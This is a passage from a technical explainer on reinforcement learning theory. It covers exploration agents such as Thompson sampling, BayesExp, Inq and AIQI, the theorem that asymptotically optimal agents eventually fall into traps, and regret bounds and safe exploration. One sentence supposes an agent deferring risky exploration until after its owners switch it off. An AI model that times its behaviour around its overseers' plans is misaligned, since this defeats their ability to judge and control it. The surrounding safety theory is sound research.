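Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal because it can commit to exploring for more than one step. Leike and colleagues describe a world in which the agent normally earns 1/2 per step but must keep checking whether a path has opened. Each check takes two steps. After the first, the agent always takes the second, even when the path is still closed and turning back would be better. In that case its value is at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$ below the optimum, or 0.045 for $\gamma = 0.9$, and this shortfall recurs forever.

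An agent can also lose a lot of reward in meeting the guarantee. In another of their examples, one known arm gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the known arm. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it loses 1 unit of reward over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling tries half of the other arms on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 units even if it pulls each arm only once.

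### BayesExp

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, has an explicit rule for when to explore. At each decision, the agent computes the most information it could expect to gain over the next effective horizon, measured by how far its weights over environments would move. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again.

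Exploration becomes rare because there is only so much to learn. The entropy of the prior,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \log \frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

is an upper limit on the information the agent can expect to gain in its whole life about which environment it is in. With an entropy of 10 nats and a fixed threshold of 0.01, it can expect at most 1,000 exploration phases, averaged over environments by their prior weights. At 459 steps each, they take up at most 459,000 steps. The actual threshold keeps falling, so exploration need not end, but it takes up a vanishing share of time if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. Under that condition, Leike reports, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

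Leike and colleagues observe that BayesExp explores its whole environment, including parts it already knows offer little reward, whereas Thompson sampling tries only policies that would be optimal in some environment it still considers possible.

### Inq

For several years nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) is strongly optimal in all of them if the effective horizon stays bounded.

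For every length $m$, Inq works out the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, called an expedition. It considers expeditions that would start now and also those that would have started $k$ steps ago, for each $k$ below $m$. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k} \right\}$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information the expedition was expected to yield at its start and $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

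Unlike Thompson sampling and BayesExp, Inq never commits to a course of action for several steps. To complete a three-step expedition, it must choose that expedition three times in a row, each time with probability at most 1/36, so the probability of completing it this way is at most 1 in 46,656. This is inefficient, but it keeps the value of Inq's policy high, because even halfway through an expedition Inq will probably return to the action it thinks best.

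The proof that exploration fades again uses the limit on information. From any step, Inq completes the best $m$-step expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$, and the expected information gain from that expedition is at least $\rho/\eta$. Each step therefore adds at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to the information Inq can expect. If $\rho$ exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, these contributions would sum to infinity, which is impossible when the prior's entropy is finite. Cohen and colleagues keep the entropy finite by making the prior weights fall slightly faster than $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

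So $\rho$ goes to zero for every $m$. Since the other term in the formula is constant, the expected information gain must also go to zero. Inq then has almost nothing left to learn from any plan of a given length, and its predictions are accurate even for actions it rarely takes. A $1/t$ rule, by contrast, lowers the exploration rate as time passes, whether or not anything remains to be discovered.

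The argument works for any fixed number of steps ahead, but it doesn't cover a number that keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They tested a simplified Inq in grid worlds where one cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10 × 10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling often sampled worlds whose reward lay beyond its six-step planning range and then moved at random.

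### AIQI

All three agents maintain a model of the environment. AIQI, which Kim and Lee published in February 2026, instead uses a Bayesian mixture of possible predictors to directly predict the discounted reward it will receive after each available action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a constant probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

Because $\tau$ never shrinks, every finite sequence of actions keeps a fixed positive probability, and AIQI will try each one infinitely often. This solves the problem with the $1/t$ rule without any bursts or expeditions. The price is that the random actions never stop costing reward, so Kim and Lee prove only the $\varepsilon$-version. For a chosen $\varepsilon$ they require

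$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}$$

along with sufficiently long and fine-grained reward predictions. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent may act at random at most once in 10,000 steps on average, and it must predict its reward over 917 steps.

The proof also assumes that the mixture contains the correct predictor for AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee handle this circularity with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

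In the two-state example, an AIQI agent with these settings that has learned to prefer $a$ would still take $b$ by chance after 20,000 steps on average. Its gap would be about 0.005 before the fall and 0 afterwards, well within the permitted 0.1 at every step.

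## Why an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated

AIQI takes the fatal action because it acts at random at a constant rate. Agents that explore more selectively also end up taking such an action, because asymptotic optimality requires it. Leike remarked in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved this as a theorem in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A later version, with Elliot Catt as a coauthor, has "Killed or Incapacitated" in its title.

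In the earlier example, action $a$ gives 0.6 at every step. Suppose $b$ leads to 0 forever, so the best policy is always to take $a$. An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will still eventually take $b$ with probability 1, because however long it has taken only $a$, its history is consistent with some computable environment in which taking $b$ next gives 1 forever.

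### Contexts and accessible events

The general proof uses contexts to define opportunities precisely. A context is a set of finite histories, for example all those in which the latest observation shows a cliff edge. The context occurs at step $t$ if the history $h_{<t}$ belongs to the set. A context is decidable if a program can tell, for any finite history, whether that history belongs to the set.

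An event is a set of infinite histories, and it happens if the agent's whole history belongs to the set. For example, "the agent reaches the cliff edge at some point" is an event, and so is "the agent never reaches the edge", although no finite history can confirm the second.

An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a computable deterministic policy $\phi$,
- a decidable context $C$ that occurs infinitely often,
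- a number of steps $k$, and
- a probability $\varepsilon > 0$

such that following $\phi$ for $k$ steps from $C$ would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$ on each occasion, independently of the others. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. In the example, the fall into the trap stays accessible for as long as the agent has not taken $b$. The policy is "take $b$", the context is "$b$ has not been taken", $k$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.

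### The No Heaven assumption

The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum:

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Cohen and Hutter call this the No Heaven assumption. Under it, the agent can still receive the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, a world that gives a reward of 1 on 99 steps out of every 100 and 0 on the remaining step satisfies the assumption, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the value never rises above about 0.994. If the steps without reward became ever rarer, the value would approach 1 and the assumption would fail.

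The assumption also fails in the original two-state example, where $a$ gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that takes $a$ there is already in heaven, and no untried action could be better. Designers could in principle create this situation deliberately by promising an agent near-maximal reward forever and building it to recognise the promise. The agent could then stop exploring, but Cohen and Hutter note that this would basically amount to freezing its policy.

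### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step in the argument is the Try Everything lemma. Under the No Heaven assumption, for any computable deterministic policy $\phi$, any decidable context $C$ that occurs infinitely often, and any length $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow $\phi$ for $m$ consecutive steps from $C$ infinitely often.

The proof extends Lattimore and Hutter's method against deterministic policies, which builds a second environment that differs from the first only if the agent does what it has been avoiding. A run is a stretch of $m$ steps on $\phi$ from $C$. The environment $\nu^n_m$ is identical to the true environment $\mu$ until the agent has completed $n$ runs, and from then on it gives a reward of 1 at every step. It is computable because its program can be built by adding programs for $\phi$ and $C$ and a run counter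 to a program for $\mu$.

Let $C^n_m$ be the set of histories in which the agent is one action short of completing run number $n$. In $\nu^n_m$, that one action would bring maximal reward forever, so

$$h_{<t} \in C^n_m \;\Longrightarrow\; V^{*}_{\nu^n_m}(h_{<t}) = 1$$

Suppose that, with positive probability, the agent acting in $\mu$ is in $C^n_m$ infinitely often. It must have declined the last action of run $n$ every time, because once it has completed the run it can never again be one action short of completing it. It therefore never triggers the change, so such a history has the same probability in $\nu^n_m$ as in $\mu$.

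An agent that randomises might have some chance of completing the run on each occasion, which would raise its value in $\nu^n_m$. But on histories where it never completes the run, the probability that it ever will goes to zero, by a standard result called Lévy's zero–one law. Its values in the two environments therefore converge. By No Heaven, the value in $\mu$ eventually stays below 1 by some fixed margin, so in $\nu^n_m$ the agent falls short of the optimal value by nearly that margin infinitely often. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent cannot do this in any computable environment. Hence, for every $n$ and $m$,

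$$P^{\pi}_{\mu}\left( h_{<t} \in C^n_m \text{ infinitely often} \right) = 0$$

The lemma follows by induction on the length of the run. Suppose the agent completes exactly $n$ runs of one step and then stops. Every later occurrence of $C$ leaves it one action short of run $n+1$. Since $C$ occurs infinitely often, so does $C^{n+1}_1$, and this has probability 0. The agent therefore keeps completing one-step runs forever. Now suppose it completes exactly $n$ runs of two steps. Each new one-step run leaves it one action short of the next two-step run, which leads to the same contradiction. The same argument extends to runs of any length.

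In the running example, an agent that never took $b$ would have a value of 0.6 forever. In the environment where the first $b$ leads to heaven, its gap would be 0.4 at every step.

The environments in the proof are only slightly more complex than the true one. Even a count of $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ takes fewer than 30 bits in Ebtekar and Cohen's encoding of whole numbers. A Bayesian agent could still give such an environment so little weight that it never acts on the possibility. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot do this, because the guarantee has to hold in each environment separately, however improbable.

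### From trying everything to destruction

The main theorem for strongly optimal agents is that, under No Heaven, for any event $E$, with probability 1 either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible.

If $E$ stays accessible, the lemma implies that the agent follows the policy that can cause $E$, for the required $k$ steps and from the required context, infinitely often. Each attempt fails with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so after $N$ attempts

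$$P(E \text{ has not happened}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

and this goes to zero as $N$ grows. The policy, context, length and probability may differ from one history to another, but there are only countably many combinations to consider (taking $\varepsilon$ to be a fraction), so the exceptions still add up to probability 0.

Let $E$ be the agent's destruction, and suppose that each attempt is fatal with probability 0.01. The chance of survival is about one half after 69 attempts, 1 per cent after 459 and 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. If each attempt is instead fatal with probability one in a million, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 693,000 attempts and to 1 per cent after about 4.6 million. A smaller fixed risk lets the agent survive longer on average, but its chance of survival still approaches zero as the attempts continue.

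The argument does depend on $\varepsilon$ staying fixed. Suppose the agent becomes harder to destroy over time, so that attempt number $j$ is fatal with probability $1/(j+1)^2$. The chance of surviving every attempt is then

$$\prod_{j=1}^{\infty} \left( 1 - \frac{1}{(j+1)^2} \right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

This agent may survive forever even though it never stops trying. The theorem still holds because the risk per attempt eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$, so the agent's destruction becomes inaccessible if it has no other way to destroy itself.

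### What counts as destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem holds for every event, so it holds for whichever definition of destruction is right, and Cohen and Hutter do not choose one. A simple definition could be that all future rewards are 0, or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. In the model, the agent goes on choosing actions forever, even if they no longer have any effect. Any simple definition will misclassify some cases.

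A footnote in the paper describes a definition for readers who doubt that a right one exists. A person at a computer terminal can in principle be modelled as a probability distribution over answers, fixed by the wiring of the brain. This person is shown the agent's history and asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. The event consists of all histories in which, at some step, the person would say yes with probability above 0.9. The proof only requires this set to be well defined, which it is, even though nobody could write it down.

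Cohen and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. In a dangerous world, an agent with real influence over its surroundings can usually find some way to destroy itself, so one that never again has a recognisable chance of doing so has probably lost most of its influence. Cohen and Hutter count both destruction and incapacitation as traps.

The formal definition of "incapacitated" is broader than the everyday meaning, however. An agent in a padded room where nothing can harm it counts as incapacitated from the first step, even if it can do everything its designers want. So does the agent above that keeps becoming harder to destroy. The theorem therefore implies destruction only in environments where destruction stays accessible, which Cohen and Hutter call dangerous. The theorem doesn't establish that the real world is dangerous in this sense, but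 they think it is, at least for humanity, which they consider very unlikely ever to lose the ability to experiment.

### Weakly optimal agents

A weakly optimal agent may have large gaps forever, as long as their share of its steps shrinks to zero. The second theorem therefore concerns contexts that occur regularly, meaning that their long-run share of all steps stays above some positive level. Under the No Heaven assumption, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

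Suppose a robot stands at a cliff edge on one step in every 100 and always refuses to jump. In the environment where jumping leads to heaven, it has a large gap on 1 per cent of its steps, so its average gap cannot go to zero. But if it reaches the edge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can refuse every time and still be weakly optimal. A strongly optimal robot would have to jump.

The published proof of the weak version does not work for long sequences of actions. Cohen and Hutter reuse the induction from the strong case. The weak version needs the shorter runs to occur regularly, but the induction shows only that they occur infinitely often. Comparing the values at the start of a run, instead of one action before its end, repairs the proof for sequences that are short relative to the effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a current value of 0.6, the repaired proof covers sequences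 of up to about 50 steps, because a reward of 1 forever that starts 50 steps from now is worth 0.605. If a longer sequence brings no reward along the way, the agent does better by never starting it, and weak optimality does not require the agent to start it. If the effective horizon keeps growing, sequences of any fixed length eventually become short enough for the repaired proof to cover.

Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, the version that Thompson sampling satisfies. Cohen and Hutter nevertheless report that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even when the No Heaven assumption fails. This is easiest to see for Inq, whose exploration depends on how much it expects to learn, not on how much reward it already receives. In simulations of a grid world with traps, all three agents kept exploring until they fell into one.

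### A certainty without a date

The theorems do not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose an agent in the running example takes $b$ with probability $0.01/t$ at step $t$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so it will eventually take $b$, but it has an 87 per cent chance of surviving the first million steps and a 75 per cent chance of surviving the first trillion. Its chance of survival falls to 1 per cent only after about $10^{200}$ steps.

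Asymptotic optimality also does not constrain an agent's behavior during any finite initial period, so an agent could put off all exploration until after the date its owners plan to switch it off. It would be safe until then, but the optimality guarantee would be of no use to its owners. To judge how dangerous a particular agent is over ten years, they would have to examine its exploration rule and the risks it faces.

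### What a smaller class of environments would change

The theorems apply to an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Cohen and Hutter chose this class because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a finite-state MDP whose state the agent can see. If the result held only for such MDPs, they argue, we could expect the problem to fade as AI improves, just as they expect self-driving cars to crash less.

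Even a much smaller class of environments can force endless exploration. In Leike's example of a path that an agent must keep checking, the class contains only one environment where the path never opens and, for each time step, one where it opens at that step. If every check carried the same risk of death, the agent would eventually die. If there were only finitely many possible opening times, the agent could check once after the last of them and then stop. It would then face the risk only once, though that check could still kill it.

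A designer could also exclude from the class every environment in which $b$ leads to a higher reward. Always taking $a$ would then be optimal throughout the class, and the agent would be safe. But the designer would need to know that $b$ is bad, and if the designer was wrong, the agent would miss the higher reward forever. One of the two authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might constantly be missing out.

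Optimality results are usually restricted to ergodic environments, where no mistake is permanent and an agent can try everything without lasting harm. Leike reports that even a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over ergodic finite-state MDPs if its prior covers only these MDPs and its effective horizon keeps growing. Cohen and Hutter compare assuming ergodicity to assuming that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms that assume bell-curve noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, but an algorithm that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically if the real world contains a trap, because it ignores that possibility.

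They extend the argument to science, and suggest that doing enough experiments to be sure of approaching an understanding of the universe would kill humanity. That follows only for a civilisation that insists on learning what is best in every computable world. Real scientists rule out possibilities by calculation. Before the first atomic bomb test, the Manhattan Project's scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and it did not. Nine years later, a process that nobody had examined made another nuclear test more than twice as powerful as calculated. Cohen and Hutter cite this error as a reason not to have fully trusted the first calculation.

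Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee its safety without some outside guidance.

### How the result differs from the older one about regret

Theorists already knew that traps rule out low regret, but in the pair of environments with the actions swapped, a learner that tosses a coin still has an even chance of escaping the trap. Cohen and Hutter consider their result stronger because it shows that agents meeting a given standard are certain to fall into a trap, and they know of no earlier work that shows this. Their theorem for strongly optimal agents states that the probability of destruction is 1 in every computable environment that has no heaven and keeps destruction accessible.

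The standard is also one that agents can meet, whereas a theorem about agents with sublinear regret in every computable environment would describe nothing.

Even so, asymptotic optimality is not the weaker standard in every respect. The bandit policy with bad pulls at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not strongly optimal, but Leike points out that its regret grows only logarithmically. In the running example, the two standards require opposite behaviour. An agent that always takes $a$ has no regret, while a strongly optimal agent eventually takes $b$ and loses 0.6 at every step from then on.

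## The assumptions of recoverability behind regret bounds

Exploring everything no longer conflicts with keeping regret low if the agent can recover from any mistake. Almost every regret bound in reinforcement learning assumes that it can. Theorists either state this assumption as a property of the environment or build it into how they count losses, where it is easier to miss.

### Worlds in which the agent can always get back

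Authors use the word "ergodic" in two senses. Cohen and colleagues use it to mean that some policy can get from any state to any other. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, call an MDP with that property communicating and reserve "ergodic" for the much stronger property that every policy reaches every state after enough steps.

A small change to the two-state example shows the difference between ergodic and communicating MDPs. Action $b$ still leads to the second state, where the agent earns nothing, but each step there now returns the agent to the first state with probability $p$. An agent that always takes $a$ never sees the second state, so the MDP is not ergodic in the strict sense. It is communicating for any $p > 0$, but at $p = 0$ the second state is a trap again.

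A weakly communicating MDP may also contain transient states, such as a start-up screen, which the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The original trap doesn't fit this definition either, because the agent can stay in the first state forever and can never return to it from the second.

In all three kinds of MDP, the best long-run average reward, called the gain, is the same from every state. An agent that has made a mistake can therefore still earn the best average afterwards, and the mistake reduces its total reward by a finite amount.

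### How the guarantee weakens as the way back gets longer

Jaksch and colleagues measure the difficulty of getting around an MDP by its diameter, the average time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[ T(s' \mid \pi, s) \right]$$

Here $T(s' \mid \pi, s)$ is the number of steps until an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ first reaches $s'$. In the modified example, going to the second state takes one step and coming back takes $1/p$ steps on average, so $D = 1/p$.

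Their algorithm, UCRL2, explores by being optimistic:

1. It estimates every reward and transition probability from its data, with a margin of error. The margins leave a set of plausible MDPs.
2. It picks the plausible MDP that offers the highest average reward, and finds a nearly optimal policy for it.
3. It follows this policy until it has doubled its number of tries of some action in some state, and then starts again from step 1.

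If the optimistic guess is right, the agent earns the reward it hoped for. If the guess is wrong, the agent collects data that count against it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after $T$ steps in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions satisfies

$$R_T \le 34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$$

(Regret here means $T$ times the gain, minus the reward earned. The best possible expected total differs from $T$ times the gain by an amount of order $D$.) The bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per step goes to zero. But no agent can lose more than 1 per step, and until the bound falls below $T$ it is empty. For the modified example, with $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives:

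| Chance of return per step | Diameter | Steps until the bound falls below $T$ | Bound on average loss after a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 million | 0.0055 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.4 billion | 0.055 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 290 billion | 0.55 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 33 trillion | 5.5 (empty) |
| 0 | infinite | never | none |

These figures are very pessimistic for such a tiny world, where a single mistake at $p = 0.001$ reduces reward by only about 1,000 units. They are so high because the bound must hold for every MDP with the same size and diameter, and because its constant is loose.

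Some dependence on $D$ is unavoidable, though. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that there are at least 10 states and 10 actions, that the diameter is not too small and that $T$ is at least $DSA$. With 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 1 million, this means that in some MDP the learner's expected regret over the first 100 million steps is at least 1.5 million. They think that a finite diameter is probably necessary for any interesting regret bound, since exploration may take the learner into a bad part of the MDP from which it needs up to $D$ steps to return.

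Optimism is a poor policy when mistakes can't be reversed. In the earlier example, $a$ gives 0.6 and $b$ leads to 0 forever. UCRL2 assumes the untried $b$ will have the best outcome consistent with its data, so it soon takes $b$.

### States that the agent cannot reach

A large diameter does not always mean that mistakes lose much reward, because a state that gives no reward may be hard to enter and easy to leave. The span is a finer measure. It is the difference between the highest and lowest bias under an optimal policy, where the bias of a state is the total reward advantage an agent gets by starting there. The span is therefore the most reward an agent can lose by being in the wrong state if it acts optimally afterwards. In the modified example, the span is $1/p$, the same as the diameter. If instead the agent needed 1,000 steps to enter the second state and one step to leave it, the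 diameter would be 1,000 and the span 1.

Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari proved a bound in 2009 that depends on the span, but their agent must know an upper limit on the span in advance. They also offered a version without this requirement. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report a major flaw in the proof of that version.

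Fruit and colleagues also point out that the assumption fails when designers list states that cannot occur, as they often do. In a standard test problem, a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, and the state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. Of the 500 combinations, 100 are unreachable from any starting position. These states pose no danger, but they make the diameter infinite. UCRL2 assigns the maximum reward to states it has never seen and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows linearly.

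Their own algorithm, TUCRL, gives up on such searches, at least for a while. Suppose the agent has tried an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times and has never reached an unvisited state that way. TUCRL then assumes that this action cannot lead to one. With 500 states and 6 actions, the threshold at step 3,000,000 is about 32 tries. Because the threshold rises with time, TUCRL reopens the question now and then, at ever longer intervals, and pays for another burst of exploration. In simulations of the taxi problem it learned while Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm did not. (For these runs Fruit and colleagues shrank the margins of error to 1 per cent of the width that the theory prescribes, so the experiment illustrates the proof and does not test it.)

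The bursts must recur because the agent cannot distinguish an unreachable state from one that is merely hard to reach. Fruit and colleagues prove this with a two-state family of MDPs. In state $x$, action $d$ gives 1/2. Action $b$ gives 0 but moves the agent with probability $\varepsilon$ to a state $y$, after which it can average 1 per step. If $\varepsilon = 0$, every try of $b$ wastes 1/2. To keep its regret logarithmic in that case, say about 14 units over a million steps, an agent can try $b$ only about 28 times. If $\varepsilon$ is really 0.001, the probability of reaching $y$ in 28 tries is less than 3 per cent. An agent that doesn't reach it loses 1/2 at nearly every step. No algorithm can have logarithmic regret at $\varepsilon = 0$ and also learn reasonably fast for every $\varepsilon$ above 0.

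The paper presents TUCRL as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, provided the agent starts in a communicating set. In the most general version, this means that the agent can return to the start from every state it can reach. The original two-state trap violates this condition because the agent cannot leave the trap once it enters. TUCRL therefore handles unreachable states but does not protect the agent from traps.

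### Resets, and losses counted from wherever the agent is

Suppose the original trap is split into episodes of 10 steps, and the agent returns to the first state after each one. An agent that takes $b$ at the first step loses 10 units, then starts the next episode knowing that $b$ is bad. Its regret over 1,000 steps is 10, whereas without resets it would be 1,000. The trap lasts for at most one episode because someone outside the problem removes the agent from it. This works only if the reset restores everything that matters. When a surgical robot starts its next operation, for example, any harm to the previous patient remains.

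Other researchers count losses only along the agent's own trajectory, even if it stays in a trap. Plaut and colleagues call this defining regret relative to prior errors.

The total can differ greatly from regret counted from the start. The agent in the earlier example takes $a$ for nine steps and the fatal $b$ at step 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the gaps between its value and the optimal value add up to about 9.6 over the first ten steps and are zero afterwards. Its regret against the policy that always takes $a$ is 999,991 after a million steps.

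Such a difference can arise without a trap. Jaksch and colleagues point to an agent with a discount factor of 0, which considers only the next reward. If regret is counted along the agent's own trajectory, it has none as long as it always takes the highest immediate reward. Suppose it earns 0.1 per step where it is, but could earn 1 per step forever after a single step without reward. It never moves, so it keeps earning 0.9 less per step than it would have after moving.

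### Recoverability without states

In a general environment no situation need ever recur, so "getting back" to a state has no clear meaning. Leike instead asks whether the agent can get back to a good value. An environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi} \left| \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

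where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for $\mu$. The formula compares two agents that both act optimally from step $t$ onwards. One has done so all along, and the other has spent the first $t-1$ steps following the worst policy there is. Recoverability requires the difference in their prospects to vanish as $t$ grows. In the original two-state example, the difference is 1 at every step after the first, since the worst policy takes $b$ at once.

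Under geometric discounting, the condition excludes even some harmless worlds. Suppose the agent can leave the second state whenever it wants, but gets no reward for one step when it does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that step always carries 1 per cent of the remaining weight, so the difference stays at 0.01 and the world is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that geometric discounting makes the assumption very strong. If the effective horizon grows, a repair of fixed length matters less and less, and every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent cannot fully observe the state. They suggest the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, under which the step without reward carries about 0.5 per cent of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.05 per cent at step 1,000,000.

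Leike's theorem shows that if the environment is recoverable and a policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean, then the regret of $\pi$ is sublinear. The theorem also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Without this limit on the horizon, the agent could spend a fixed share of its life on each period of exploration.

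The proof compares $\pi$ with the policy $\pi_m$ that earns the most over the first $m$ steps.

1. By recoverability, the histories that $\pi$ and $\pi_m$ have produced by a late step $t$ offer nearly the same optimal value on average.
2. By asymptotic optimality in mean, $\pi$ nearly attains the optimal value on its own histories.
3. Since $\pi_m$ cannot do better than the optimal value on its histories, its expected discounted reward from step $t$ onwards exceeds that of $\pi$ by less than any chosen $\varepsilon$, once $t$ is beyond some step $t_0$.
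4. A lemma turns this statement about discounted rewards into a bound on the average regret per step:

$$\frac{R_m(\pi,\mu)}{m} \le \varepsilon + \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,t_0 + \varepsilon + c\,H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}, \qquad c = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

As $m$ grows, the right-hand side tends to $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as one likes. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $t_0 = 10{,}000$ and the horizon is 459 steps, the regret over a million steps is at most about 20,400, or 2 per cent. However, the theorem gives no way to calculate $t_0$, so it can't be used to predict how long the agent will take to reach this level of regret.

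A trap breaks step 1. If $\pi$ has taken the fatal action and $\pi_m$ has not, the optimal value is 0 after $\pi$'s history and 1 after $\pi_m$'s, and no later action can close the gap. Step 2 still holds trivially, because the optimal value in the trap is 0 and the agent attains it.

Leike and colleagues call the recoverability assumption necessary, because without it even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and 0 ever after, and another gives 0.5 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first has a normalized discounted value of 0.65 and the second 0.5. The optimal discounted policy therefore takes the first action, and after ten steps it receives 0.5 less per step than the second would have given. With the assumption, every countable class of environments is learnable, for example by Thompson sampling.

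### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that other authors treat ergodicity (in the weaker sense) as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own. Instead of assuming that the world is ergodic, they allow the agent to explore only as long as it could probably return to its starting state.

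The agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over MDPs. At a random time $T$, someone recalls it. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a single return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[ P\left(\pi_r \text{ leads from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0\right) \right] \ge \delta$$

where $s_0$ is home and $s_T$ is where $\pi_o$ has taken the agent by the time of the recall.

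The same $\pi_r$ has to work for the whole belief. Suppose two MDPs are equally likely, the way back leads up in one and left in the other, and a wrong guess is final. A way back exists in both, but the agent does not know which way it leads, so it should not go. Averaging the possible MDPs into one is also a mistake. If a return path always works in one MDP and never works in the other, each attempt in the average MDP succeeds half the time, and the probability that ten attempts all fail is only 1 in 1,024. The agent actually has an even chance of being stuck forever.

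Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. This condition subtracts a penalty for every transition the agent is unsure of, and so rules out some safe policies.

One test of the method used a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could get permanently stuck in a crater. The score measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps. Ordinary exploration scored 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck. Avoiding craters it couldn't leave let the rover keep exploring, and the score rose to 7,680 with a required return probability of 0.98 and to 35,975 with 0.70.

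The method depends on the agent having accurate beliefs about its environment. The rover started with a height map from orbit and could measure slopes from a distance, so it learned about dangerous ground before driving onto it. An agent without such information has no grounds for thinking any return likely. The guarantee also weakens over repeated missions. If a rover goes on 100 independent missions, each with a return probability of 0.98, the chance that it comes back from all of them is 13 per cent.

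An agent may also be harmed in a state it can return from. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares several explorers on Martian terrain and concludes that a rover needs both safe steps and a safe way back. One explorer avoided unsafe steps but did not check for a way back, and it quickly reached a spot with no safe path onward. Another checked only for a way back and judged every state reachable, including the crater.

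### Learning about each danger before meeting it

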